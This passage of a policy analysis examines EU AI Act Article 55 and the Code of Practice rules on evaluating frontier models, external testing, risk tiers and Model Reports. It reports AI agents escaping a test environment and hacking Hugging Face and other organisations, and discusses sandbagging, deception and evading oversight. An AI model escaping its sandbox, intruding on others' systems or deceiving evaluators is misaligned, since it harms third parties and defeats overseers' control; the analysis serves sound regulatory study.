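Paragraph 1(a) requires developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues complained that evaluation methods were not standardised. But the requirements for standardised and state-of-the-art methods can conflict, because a standard takes years to agree, by which time the best testers may be using different methods. The clause names no specific test, which avoids the ossification that the July paper warned about. A benchmark that was respectable in 2024 but that every new model passes in 2026 would no longer meet the requirement.

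The developer must also carry out and document adversarial testing. A company that runs no adversarial tests therefore breaks the law, which closes the main loophole in the US order. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the developer must keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation methods and results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 does not require the developer to send the results unless asked.

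Finally, the testing must be done "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A developer that found a serious problem, filed the report and changed nothing would have difficulty arguing that it had tested for this purpose. Dangerous capability evaluations clearly serve this purpose, since the Act defines systemic risk by reference to capabilities. The case for propensity evaluations is less direct, because the clause does not mention a model's tendencies. But Recital 110 refers to problems of control and alignment, which are hard to assess by measuring capabilities alone. CSET describes the Act as relatively vague about how to carry out these duties, and the code of practice supplies most of the detail.

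### What Article 55 leaves open

Parliament's draft required testing before release, but Article 55 does not specify when testing must take place. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model is first placed on the market, and a court would probably give that some weight. The article does not require developers to test a smaller model before a large training run or to stop at intervals during the run, both of which Shevlane and colleagues proposed.

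The article doesn't require outside testers either, so a developer could have its own staff do all the testing. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, and Annex XI calls for a description of "internal and/or external" adversarial testing where applicable. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

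The developer has to mitigate systemic risks, but the Act doesn't set a level of risk above which a model can't be released, and no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale. Article 55 supports only the expectation that the developer has looked for large-scale risks and done something about them. This is weaker than Bertuzzi's suggestion that Europeans can, at least in theory, trust a model available in the EU to be safe.

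The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the EU AI Act in 2026, seems to have left these provisions unchanged. The European Commission's consolidated text marks the amendments, and there are none in Articles 51 and 52. The Commission summarised its original proposal as mainly later deadlines for high-risk systems, simpler paperwork and more central oversight, with no change to the duty to evaluate models.

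### What the Commission can do

Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All four of CSET's examples are in this older group.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers over model developers:

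1. It can demand documents and information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that a company that ignores a request gets another one, and then risks a fine.
2. It can evaluate the model itself if the information is not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model, including its source code.
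3. It can tell the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Commission's power to evaluate models allows for external evaluation, but only on the Commission's initiative. Its power to withdraw a model is the closest the Act comes to a release condition. Unlike a licence, this power requires no approval before release, and the model stays on the market until the Commission finds a reason to remove it.

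How well this works will depend on who does it. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. It also plans to use outside experts. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be.

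### The first requests, and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases

In July 2026, shortly before the powers took effect on 2 August, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported.

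The Commission first used its powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft, by people or by AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It asked about outside evaluators although Article 55 does not require developers to have any. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

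Virkkunen did not name the developers. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the Euronews report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. It is not entirely clear whether these requests were new or the ones from August, because the subjects Virkkunen described in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) were much the same.

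At about the same time, Virkkunen urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests, according to a photo caption in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Act doesn't make release conditional on passing such tests, so she could only urge companies to do this.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

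Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had announced no findings or fines against either company.

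### Whether the Act covers testing

Both incidents happened during testing, and any investigation will have to address that because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* cites two provisions: Article 2(8), which excludes these activities from the Act's scope, and Article 3(63), whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

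Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and that nobody drafting it had imagined agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both positions.

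Scannell has the plainer reading of the text. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, and a company that loses control of a model has hardly made it available. The comparison with a virus may be a reason to want such a law, but it doesn't show that the Act applies. Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions gives the Commission little help, because the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental break-in doesn't fit that description well.

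Article 55 may give the Commission a better argument, because the duty to assess and mitigate covers risks that may stem from a model's "development". Once a company puts a model on the EU market, officials could ask whether it properly assessed the risks of developing that model, including the risk of an escape. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which may be the same argument. It would work only for released models, and it would be weaker if the escape happened before release and the company had fixed the problem by then.

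The answer also matters for internal use. Recital 97 suggests that the duties do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, as long as this use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Developers increasingly use their strongest models to write code and do research before anyone outside can buy access. If the exemption is as wide as Scannell thinks, a developer could run such a model for months with no duty under Article 55 to evaluate it. The coding assistant in the May 2023 paper was meant to illustrate this situation.

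## The EU Code of Practice: what counts as an adequate evaluation

Article 55 requires developers to test their most capable models with state-of-the-art methods, but it doesn't describe those methods. The Safety and Security chapter of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) does, and it is the most detailed official text on how to test a frontier model. The Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025. The Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright.

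### What signing the Code means

Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the chapter, which the European Commission says involves less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does.

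The Act reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies, for companies that follow formal European standards. CSET overstates the benefit of signing the Code when it says that signatories receive this presumption. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could follow every measure and still, at least in theory, face a fine for breaching Article 55. CSET's other claim, that the Code indicates how thorough regulators may expect other companies to be, is better supported.

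### The risks a developer must assess

Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to develop or use such weapons, or significantly increases the damage they can do. Accidents count as well as attacks.
- Loss of control. People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
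- Cyber offence. The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation. The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

The definition in the 2023 US order gave the first three as examples and left out manipulation.

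The developer must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power and harm to animals. The developer then decides which of these risks meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, and it can conclude that none does. This gives it much more freedom than it has with the four specified risks.

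For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios describing how the harm might come about. These scenarios later help determine how much effort the testers must make.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The Code separates three sources of risk: capabilities, propensities and affordances. Affordances are features of the model's set-up and surroundings, such as the tools it can use, the computing power available to it and how closely people supervise it. A model that can plan a cyberattack is more dangerous with an internet connection than without one, even though its capabilities are the same.

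The chapter lists 14 capabilities. Eight of the nine in the May 2023 paper have a clear counterpart there, including situational awareness, which the Code describes as a model's ability to reason about itself and know whether someone is evaluating it. The ninth, political strategy, appears only as part of a general ability to plan, forecast and strategise. The Code adds several others, such as evading human oversight, learning new tasks and controlling physical systems.

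The Code's ten propensities include the main warning signs from 2023, such as a model pursuing its own goals, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems. The Code lists "harmful resistance to goal modification" in place of resistance to shutdown, though its definition of loss of control mentions shutdown. It also lists hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. Shevlane and colleagues had left out harm from models that do important tasks badly, because they thought existing kinds of test would suit it better.

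These lists guide the search for risks but do not oblige the developer to test for every item. Measure 3.2, the main rule on testing, requires evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Because of the "and/or", a developer could argue that capability tests alone are enough for some risks. That would be hard to argue for loss of control, since the Code traces that risk to misalignment, deception and power-seeking. So the Code gives propensity evaluations a firmer basis than Article 55 does, but does not require them for every risk.

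### From a list of risks to an estimate

The developer analyses each risk in several ways, which may overlap.

A provider begins by gathering information that doesn't depend on the model (Measure 3.1). It might search the scientific literature, study past incidents, interview experts or look at what competing models can do. To judge how much difference a model makes to cyberattacks, for example, it first needs to know how much skill an attack takes today. The provider must use this research when designing its tests.

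Measure 3.2 then requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and suit both the model and the risk. They must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted. The Code leaves the choice of other methods to the developer. Its examples include sets of questions, practical tasks, red-teaming, simulations and three more specialised methods:

- human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help;
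- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous property so that they can study it;
- proxy evaluations, which use harmless or public material in place of classified information.

Next, the developer works out how each scenario could lead to harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It can express the estimate as a range of percentages and a sum in euros, or as a rating such as "moderate". A rating may avoid the false precision of a made-up percentage, but it is harder for a regulator to check or compare with another company's.

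The Code also fills a gap in Article 55 by specifying when to test. The developer runs lighter tests, which can be automatic, at points set out in its safety framework, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation. It must carry out the full assessment at least before it puts the model on the EU market, though worrying results from the lighter tests can bring this forward. A model that a company only uses internally might never get the full assessment, but the Code still calls for some testing during development.

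### The standards for a full evaluation

Appendix 3 sets the standards for the full assessment, and the lighter tests don't have to meet them.

#### Scientific rigour

An evaluation needs internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. A developer might show this by using a large enough sample, repeating the test under different conditions, or keeping test questions out of the training data. This partly addresses Shevlane and colleagues' worry that models might learn to pass the tests.

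External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The developer might document how the test differs from real use. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The Code's suggested evidence includes a successful repetition by independent researchers, or enough material for the AI Office to check the work.

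#### Elicitation

Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation. They must minimise the risk that they underestimate the model or that it deceives them, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The Code mentions giving the model more computing time as one technique. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the developer's scenarios. They must also give the model the kind of tools and software it will have in real use.

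Developers were already doing some of this by late 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with developers' published reports. It describes cyber tests with flexible limits on the length of the model's work, and weapons tests for which developers reported whether any of five attempts succeeded.

#### Safeguards

A developer must also test its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, if its case for release depends on them. The tests must include attempts to defeat the safeguards by tricking the model or training it further. The developer must also consider whether the safeguards will become less effective over time. Safeguards that the case depends on more heavily require more thorough testing.

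#### Testers and resources

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and recognised evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. Teams must also have adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, because a software bug or an unnoticed refusal can make a model look less capable than it is.

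The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests. This is close to the minimum testing period that Shevlane and colleagues suggested regulation could set.

Testers must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing only the finished product may mostly measure how often it refuses. The developer must also protect the model while giving this access, because a version without safeguards is an attractive target for theft.

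Many of these standards depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a developer can't defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors use the same one. Applying that definition requires people who know what the state of the art is. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on this chapter, warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the chapter's drafters called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, far more than the office had working on AI safety in 2026.

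### When outsiders must test the model

Article 55 allows a developer to do all its own testing, but Appendix 3.5 of the Code generally requires independent external evaluators, in addition to the developer's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must receive adequate access, information, time and resources. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and free to reach their own conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk and in testing models, and must protect confidential information.

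The developer may not store or analyse the external testers' questions and the model's answers without permission. This helps evaluators keep their tests private, as the May 2023 paper proposed.

One of the two exceptions applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this as an exemption after "reasonable efforts". But the Code sets no minimum for what the developer must offer, so evaluators might decline because of poor pay or terms.

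The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about how it works. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, it assumes it only if the developer has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
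3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer must then compare the new model with the reference model. The new model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm. It must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk, and have no known difference, for example in design or safeguards, that could make it materially more dangerous. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify to skip outside testing for manipulation but still need it for cyberattacks.

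This exception is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A model that clearly advances the frontier should fail the benchmark condition, so the exception shouldn't cover the models that most need outside scrutiny. But it has two weaknesses. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had a full assessment. The Code also doesn't clearly stop a developer from comparing each model with the one before it, even if the small gains add up to a large one.

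After releasing a model, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Shevlane and colleagues proposed similar research access alongside formal audits.

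### An example: help with biological weapons

Suppose a developer has trained a new model that is better at biology than anything it has released. The "similarly safe" exception won't apply. To test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, the developer might proceed as follows:

1. It writes scenarios. In one, a person with some training in biology works alone. In another, a small group with laboratory experience uses the model to solve problems as they arise.
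2. It reads the literature and interviews biosecurity experts to learn which steps usually defeat such people, and what they could already find online.
3. It reviews the automated question tests that it ran during training. A sudden jump in the scores would be a reason to look more closely.
4. It opens a public call for external evaluators. If the call lasts 20 business days and the testing then takes another 20, this alone takes eight weeks, so it has to start well before the planned release.
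5. Its own specialists and the outsiders test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. They give it tools and several attempts, look for signs of sandbagging, and spend some time exploring without a script.
6. It runs an uplift study in which volunteers attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills.
7. It tests the version it plans to sell, with experts trying to get past the refusals and filters.
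8. It combines the results into an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, and compares this with the risk tiers in its safety framework.

The uplift study shows why the Code mentions sample size and statistical power. Suppose that 30 volunteers use the model and the internet, and 12 of them (40%) complete the task. Another 30 use only the internet, and 6 (20%) complete it. The model seems to have doubled the success rate. But the standard error of the difference is

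√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.115

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 20-point difference, from about −3 to +43 percentage points. The developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant uplift, which would reassure people for no good reason. With 120 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 9 to 31 points, and the developer would have to report that the model helps.

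A developer that hopes to find no effect has a reason to run a small study. The Code names statistical power only as one way to demonstrate internal validity, so the AI Office would decide whether a small study is good enough.

### How the drafts changed

The drafters published three drafts before the final text. Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the first to 14 November 2024 and notes that it called for "best-in-class" evaluation practices. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reports that this draft also required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and suggested the AI Office as one of the testers.

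The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) followed in December and listed five risks that every signatory would assess. Four closely resemble those in the final Code, and the fifth was large-scale illegal discrimination. The final text includes discrimination only as an example of a risk that developers should consider. This is a loss for people who wanted the Code to protect fundamental rights as firmly as it guards against catastrophes.

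The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) appeared in March 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, complained that its safeguards were much weaker than the first draft's and that it covered a narrower range of risks. But the institute welcomed one improvement on the second draft, which would make it harder for developers to excuse themselves from external assessment.

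| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A wider range than in March 2025 | "Sufficient" independent testing, possibly by the AI Office |
| December 2024 | Five, including illegal discrimination | Easier to avoid than in March 2025 |
| March 2025 | A narrower range than in November 2024 | External risk assessment, unless the model is "sufficiently safe" |
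| Final, July 2025 | Four | External model evaluations, unless the model is similar to a safe one or the developer finds no qualified evaluator |

The final text also narrowed the role of outsiders. The third draft called for independent assessments of systemic risk "including model evaluations", so outsiders would have judged the risk as a whole. Appendix 3.5 of the final text requires only independent model evaluations. The final Code also mentions outside checks on the developer's risk management, but only "as appropriate". The Code firmly adopts only one of the two external audits that the May 2023 paper proposed, the audit of the model.

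On balance, the rule on external testing held up fairly well during drafting. The final text defines independence and sets out what evaluators should receive, which leaves less room for argument than a requirement for "sufficient" testing would have. CSET judged in July 2025 that the chapter went far beyond what companies were then doing.

### Comparison with the 2023 list of good tests

A table in the May 2023 paper lists 11 desirable qualities for evaluations of extreme risks. Some apply to a single test and others to a developer's tests as a whole. Most have a counterpart in the Code.

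| Quality in the 2023 paper | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Cover as many plausible threats as possible | Four fixed risks, plus others the developer identifies |
| Use both automated tests and human testers | Allows both, without requiring the combination |
| Study the model's internal processes as well as its behaviour | Access to internal activity where appropriate, but no duty to study it |
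| Search deliberately for failures | Open-ended testing, while Article 55 itself requires adversarial testing |
| Rule out that the model is only pretending to be safe | Minimise the risk of deception |
| Bring out hidden abilities | State-of-the-art elicitation |
| Test throughout development | Lighter tests along the way, the full assessment before release |
| Test the model both alone and as part of a larger system | Match the tools and software expected in real use |
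| Make some results easy for non-experts to understand | No equivalent |
| Include tasks of widely varying difficulty | No equivalent |
| Avoid causing unacceptable risks during the test | Security measures for the model, but no general rule on harm to others |

The difference on deception is probably deliberate. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that researchers would "ultimately" need tests that rule out deception. No such test existed when the drafters wrote the Code, so companies could not have met a requirement to use one.

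The omission on safe testing looks more serious after the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The Code's security measures do include sandboxes, isolated environments for running a model, but their stated purpose is to stop a model from copying itself out. A model can break into another company's computers without copying its own weights out of the sandbox.

### The authors the papers and the Code share

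The AI Office selected nine independent experts to lead the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter. Two of the nine had co-written at least one of the 2023 papers. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the May paper, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Markus Anderljung, the first author of the July paper and a co-author of the May one, was a vice-chair of the group on governance.

This connection is much clearer than any between the papers and the AI Act itself, but it doesn't prove that a particular clause came from the papers. A third group, led by Matthias Samwald with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl, was responsible for risk assessment, the subject closest to testing. The drafters also received 427 submissions before they began, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. By 2025, terms such as "power-seeking" were common in AI safety research, so their appearance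 in both texts is weak evidence of copying.

The Act states a short duty and the Code, which is easier to revise, sets out detailed methods, much as *From Principles to Rules* (Anderljung et al., 2024) recommended. In their statement, the drafters recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases.

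## The EU Code of Practice: from evaluation results to the decision to release

The AI Act sets no level of risk above which a developer can't release a model, but the Code of Practice comes closer to doing so. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows signatories to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This condition is much like the one researchers proposed in 2023, except that each company decides for itself what "acceptable" means.

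### Risk tiers

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of the safety frameworks that Anthropic and others began publishing in 2023. The framework must state who is responsible for systemic risks and how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable.

The company must define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks (weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation), but it can use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers don't suit them. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. They must refer to the model's capabilities and may also take its propensities into account. A company could therefore define its tiers for loss of control by what a model can do, without mentioning what it tends to do.

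In the Framework, the company outlines the safeguards it would need for each tier and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the Framework.

When a company compares a model with its criteria, it must add a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, later improvements, and safeguards that people learn to defeat. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose a company's next tier for biological weapons starts where novices using the model can complete 50% of a harmless laboratory task similar to weapons work. In the company's study, they complete 40%, but its last two models each gained about 15 points after release, once users had found better prompts and tools. Adding 15 points gives 55%, so the company should treat the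 new model as having reached the tier.

### The decision to proceed

If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce them to an acceptable level before it proceeds. It adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. If necessary, it also keeps the model off the market, restricts its use, or withdraws it after release.

This closely matches what both 2023 papers proposed for models with severe risks. Unlike METR's 2023 account of responsible scaling policies, the Code has no explicit exception for a company whose rivals are about to do something worse. A company could try to write one into its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify it to the AI Office.

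Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside experts to help write a common standard, but under the Code, two companies could get the same test results for similar models and one could release its model while the other held back. The Framework must state whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision, but the Code doesn't require them to have any.

CSET argues that fixing the criteria in advance at least stops companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk when a release is near. This is only partly true, because a company can update its Framework at any time and the Code sets no waiting period between an update and a release. The Code does require a changelog that explains what changed and why, so a company that raised its threshold the week before a launch would have to tell the AI Office.

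The Commission could still find a company's criteria too lax to satisfy Article 55, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But it would have no official threshold to compare them with.

### When to assess a model

| When | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| At trigger points throughout the model's life | Run lighter tests, which can be automatic |
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release | Approve its Framework |
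| Before release in the EU | Complete the full assessment and decide whether the risks are acceptable |
| When something materially undermines the case for release | Repeat the full assessment where necessary and update its report |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Send the AI Office an updated report, with some exceptions |
| At least every 12 months after release | Review the Framework and whether the company has followed it |

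The company chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in the Framework. They can be amounts of training computation, dates, stages of development or moments when more people get access to the model. Shevlane and colleagues proposed similar testing at intervals.

After release, many events can undermine the case for a model. The company might train it further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computing power to answer each question. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before customers get the changed model. A serious incident or near miss can also undermine the case, even if it involved a similar model from another company, and so can a major improvement in evaluation methods. If researchers discovered a prompting method that made existing models much more capable, as they did with GPT-3, signatories might have to reconsider models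 they had already released.

The update is due every six months, while Anderljung and colleagues suggested a lighter reassessment perhaps every three months. A company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if it qualifies as "similarly safe" for every risk.

### Training and internal use

The rule on whether to proceed covers a model's "development" and "use" as well as its release, and the glossary defines "use" to include use by the company itself. Taken literally, the rule requires a signatory to stop training a model, or stop using it in-house, if the risks are unacceptable.

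The Code's timetable for risk assessment is less strict than its rule on accepting risks. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, has its staff use it for research until September, and then releases it. On a strict reading of the rule, the company must decide that the risks are acceptable before its staff start using the model. But the only fixed deadline for a first full assessment is the release in September. Until then, the company may rely on lighter tests at trigger points it chose itself.

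If the AI Act exempts unreleased models as broadly as some lawyers believe, the Commission may be unable to fine a signatory that breaks its promise about internal use.

A company must tell the AI Office how it has used the model, including whether the model helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. In this example, the report would not arrive until around September, after eight months of internal use.

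### The Model Report

Signatories promise to send the AI Office their test results without being asked, in a Safety and Security Model Report. This gives the EU something close to the formal reporting process that Shevlane and colleagues proposed. The report includes:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
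- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- available reports from external evaluators, or an explanation of why no external evaluator took part;
- how the company intends the model to behave, including its system prompt (standing instructions that the model gets before a user writes anything);
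- a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples are useful because a company can't pick only the flattering ones. Five is not many, but the AI Office can ask for more.

The AI Office must get the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still promptly send an interim version that justifies the release and describes anything that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new method for making models more capable. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) therefore overstates the requirement when it says that the company must submit the report before release. The interim version doesn't have to include the detailed test results, so officials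 may not see those until three weeks after customers get the model. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model, whether or not the full report is on time.

The public may see much less. A company must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the report on a "similarly safe" model. CSET criticises these limits because they make it harder for outsiders to examine a company's safety practices.

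### Who signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. This number is a poor guide to how many follow the safety chapter in practice, because the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies without such models may also sign it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

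Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter. The company said in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that other parts of the AI Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far. xAI must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

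Meta refused to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list either. A company that doesn't sign has no duty to follow the Code's procedures or send Model Reports. But it must still show that its own methods satisfy Article 55, without the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (2025) notes.

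Developers will find the Code difficult to ignore in practice. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* predicts that regulators will use it as a benchmark for companies that haven't signed. The AI Office sent its first information requests in August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026), Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, concludes that the office expected developers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

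### Criticism from industry and safety researchers

Some companies signed while complaining about the rules. Google warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI called for pragmatic, proportionate and flexible rules. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Bertuzzi reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, which gives that accusation some basis, though Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline.

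The Code already addresses part of the complaint about flexibility. It requires assessments to be proportionate to the risk, lets small companies write less detailed reports, and recognises that other methods may achieve the same safety more efficiently. It also lets companies set their own risk tiers, which is an even larger concession.

Safety researchers object to that freedom. CSET observes that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution when companies decide how much risk to impose on society. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers also decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper objects that developers are not required to disclose these choices as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without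 dictating them.

Her complaint is too broad when applied to signatories. They must explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed and keep a record of key decisions in case the Office asks for it. But the Code doesn't specifically require them to explain why they stopped testing, and the public may never see any of these explanations. The drafters also had limited room to set a common standard, because they were writing a guide to an Act that doesn't define an acceptable level of risk.

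Another criticism, made in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), is that the Code requires measurable tiers and risk thresholds without enough practical guidance on how to turn them into a working system. In October 2026 the EU published further guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), which includes a detailed checklist for deciding who in a company oversees, manages and checks its systemic risks. The checklist makes it easier to see who is responsible for a decision, but it doesn't settle how much risk that person may accept.

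### How companies' practice compares with the Code

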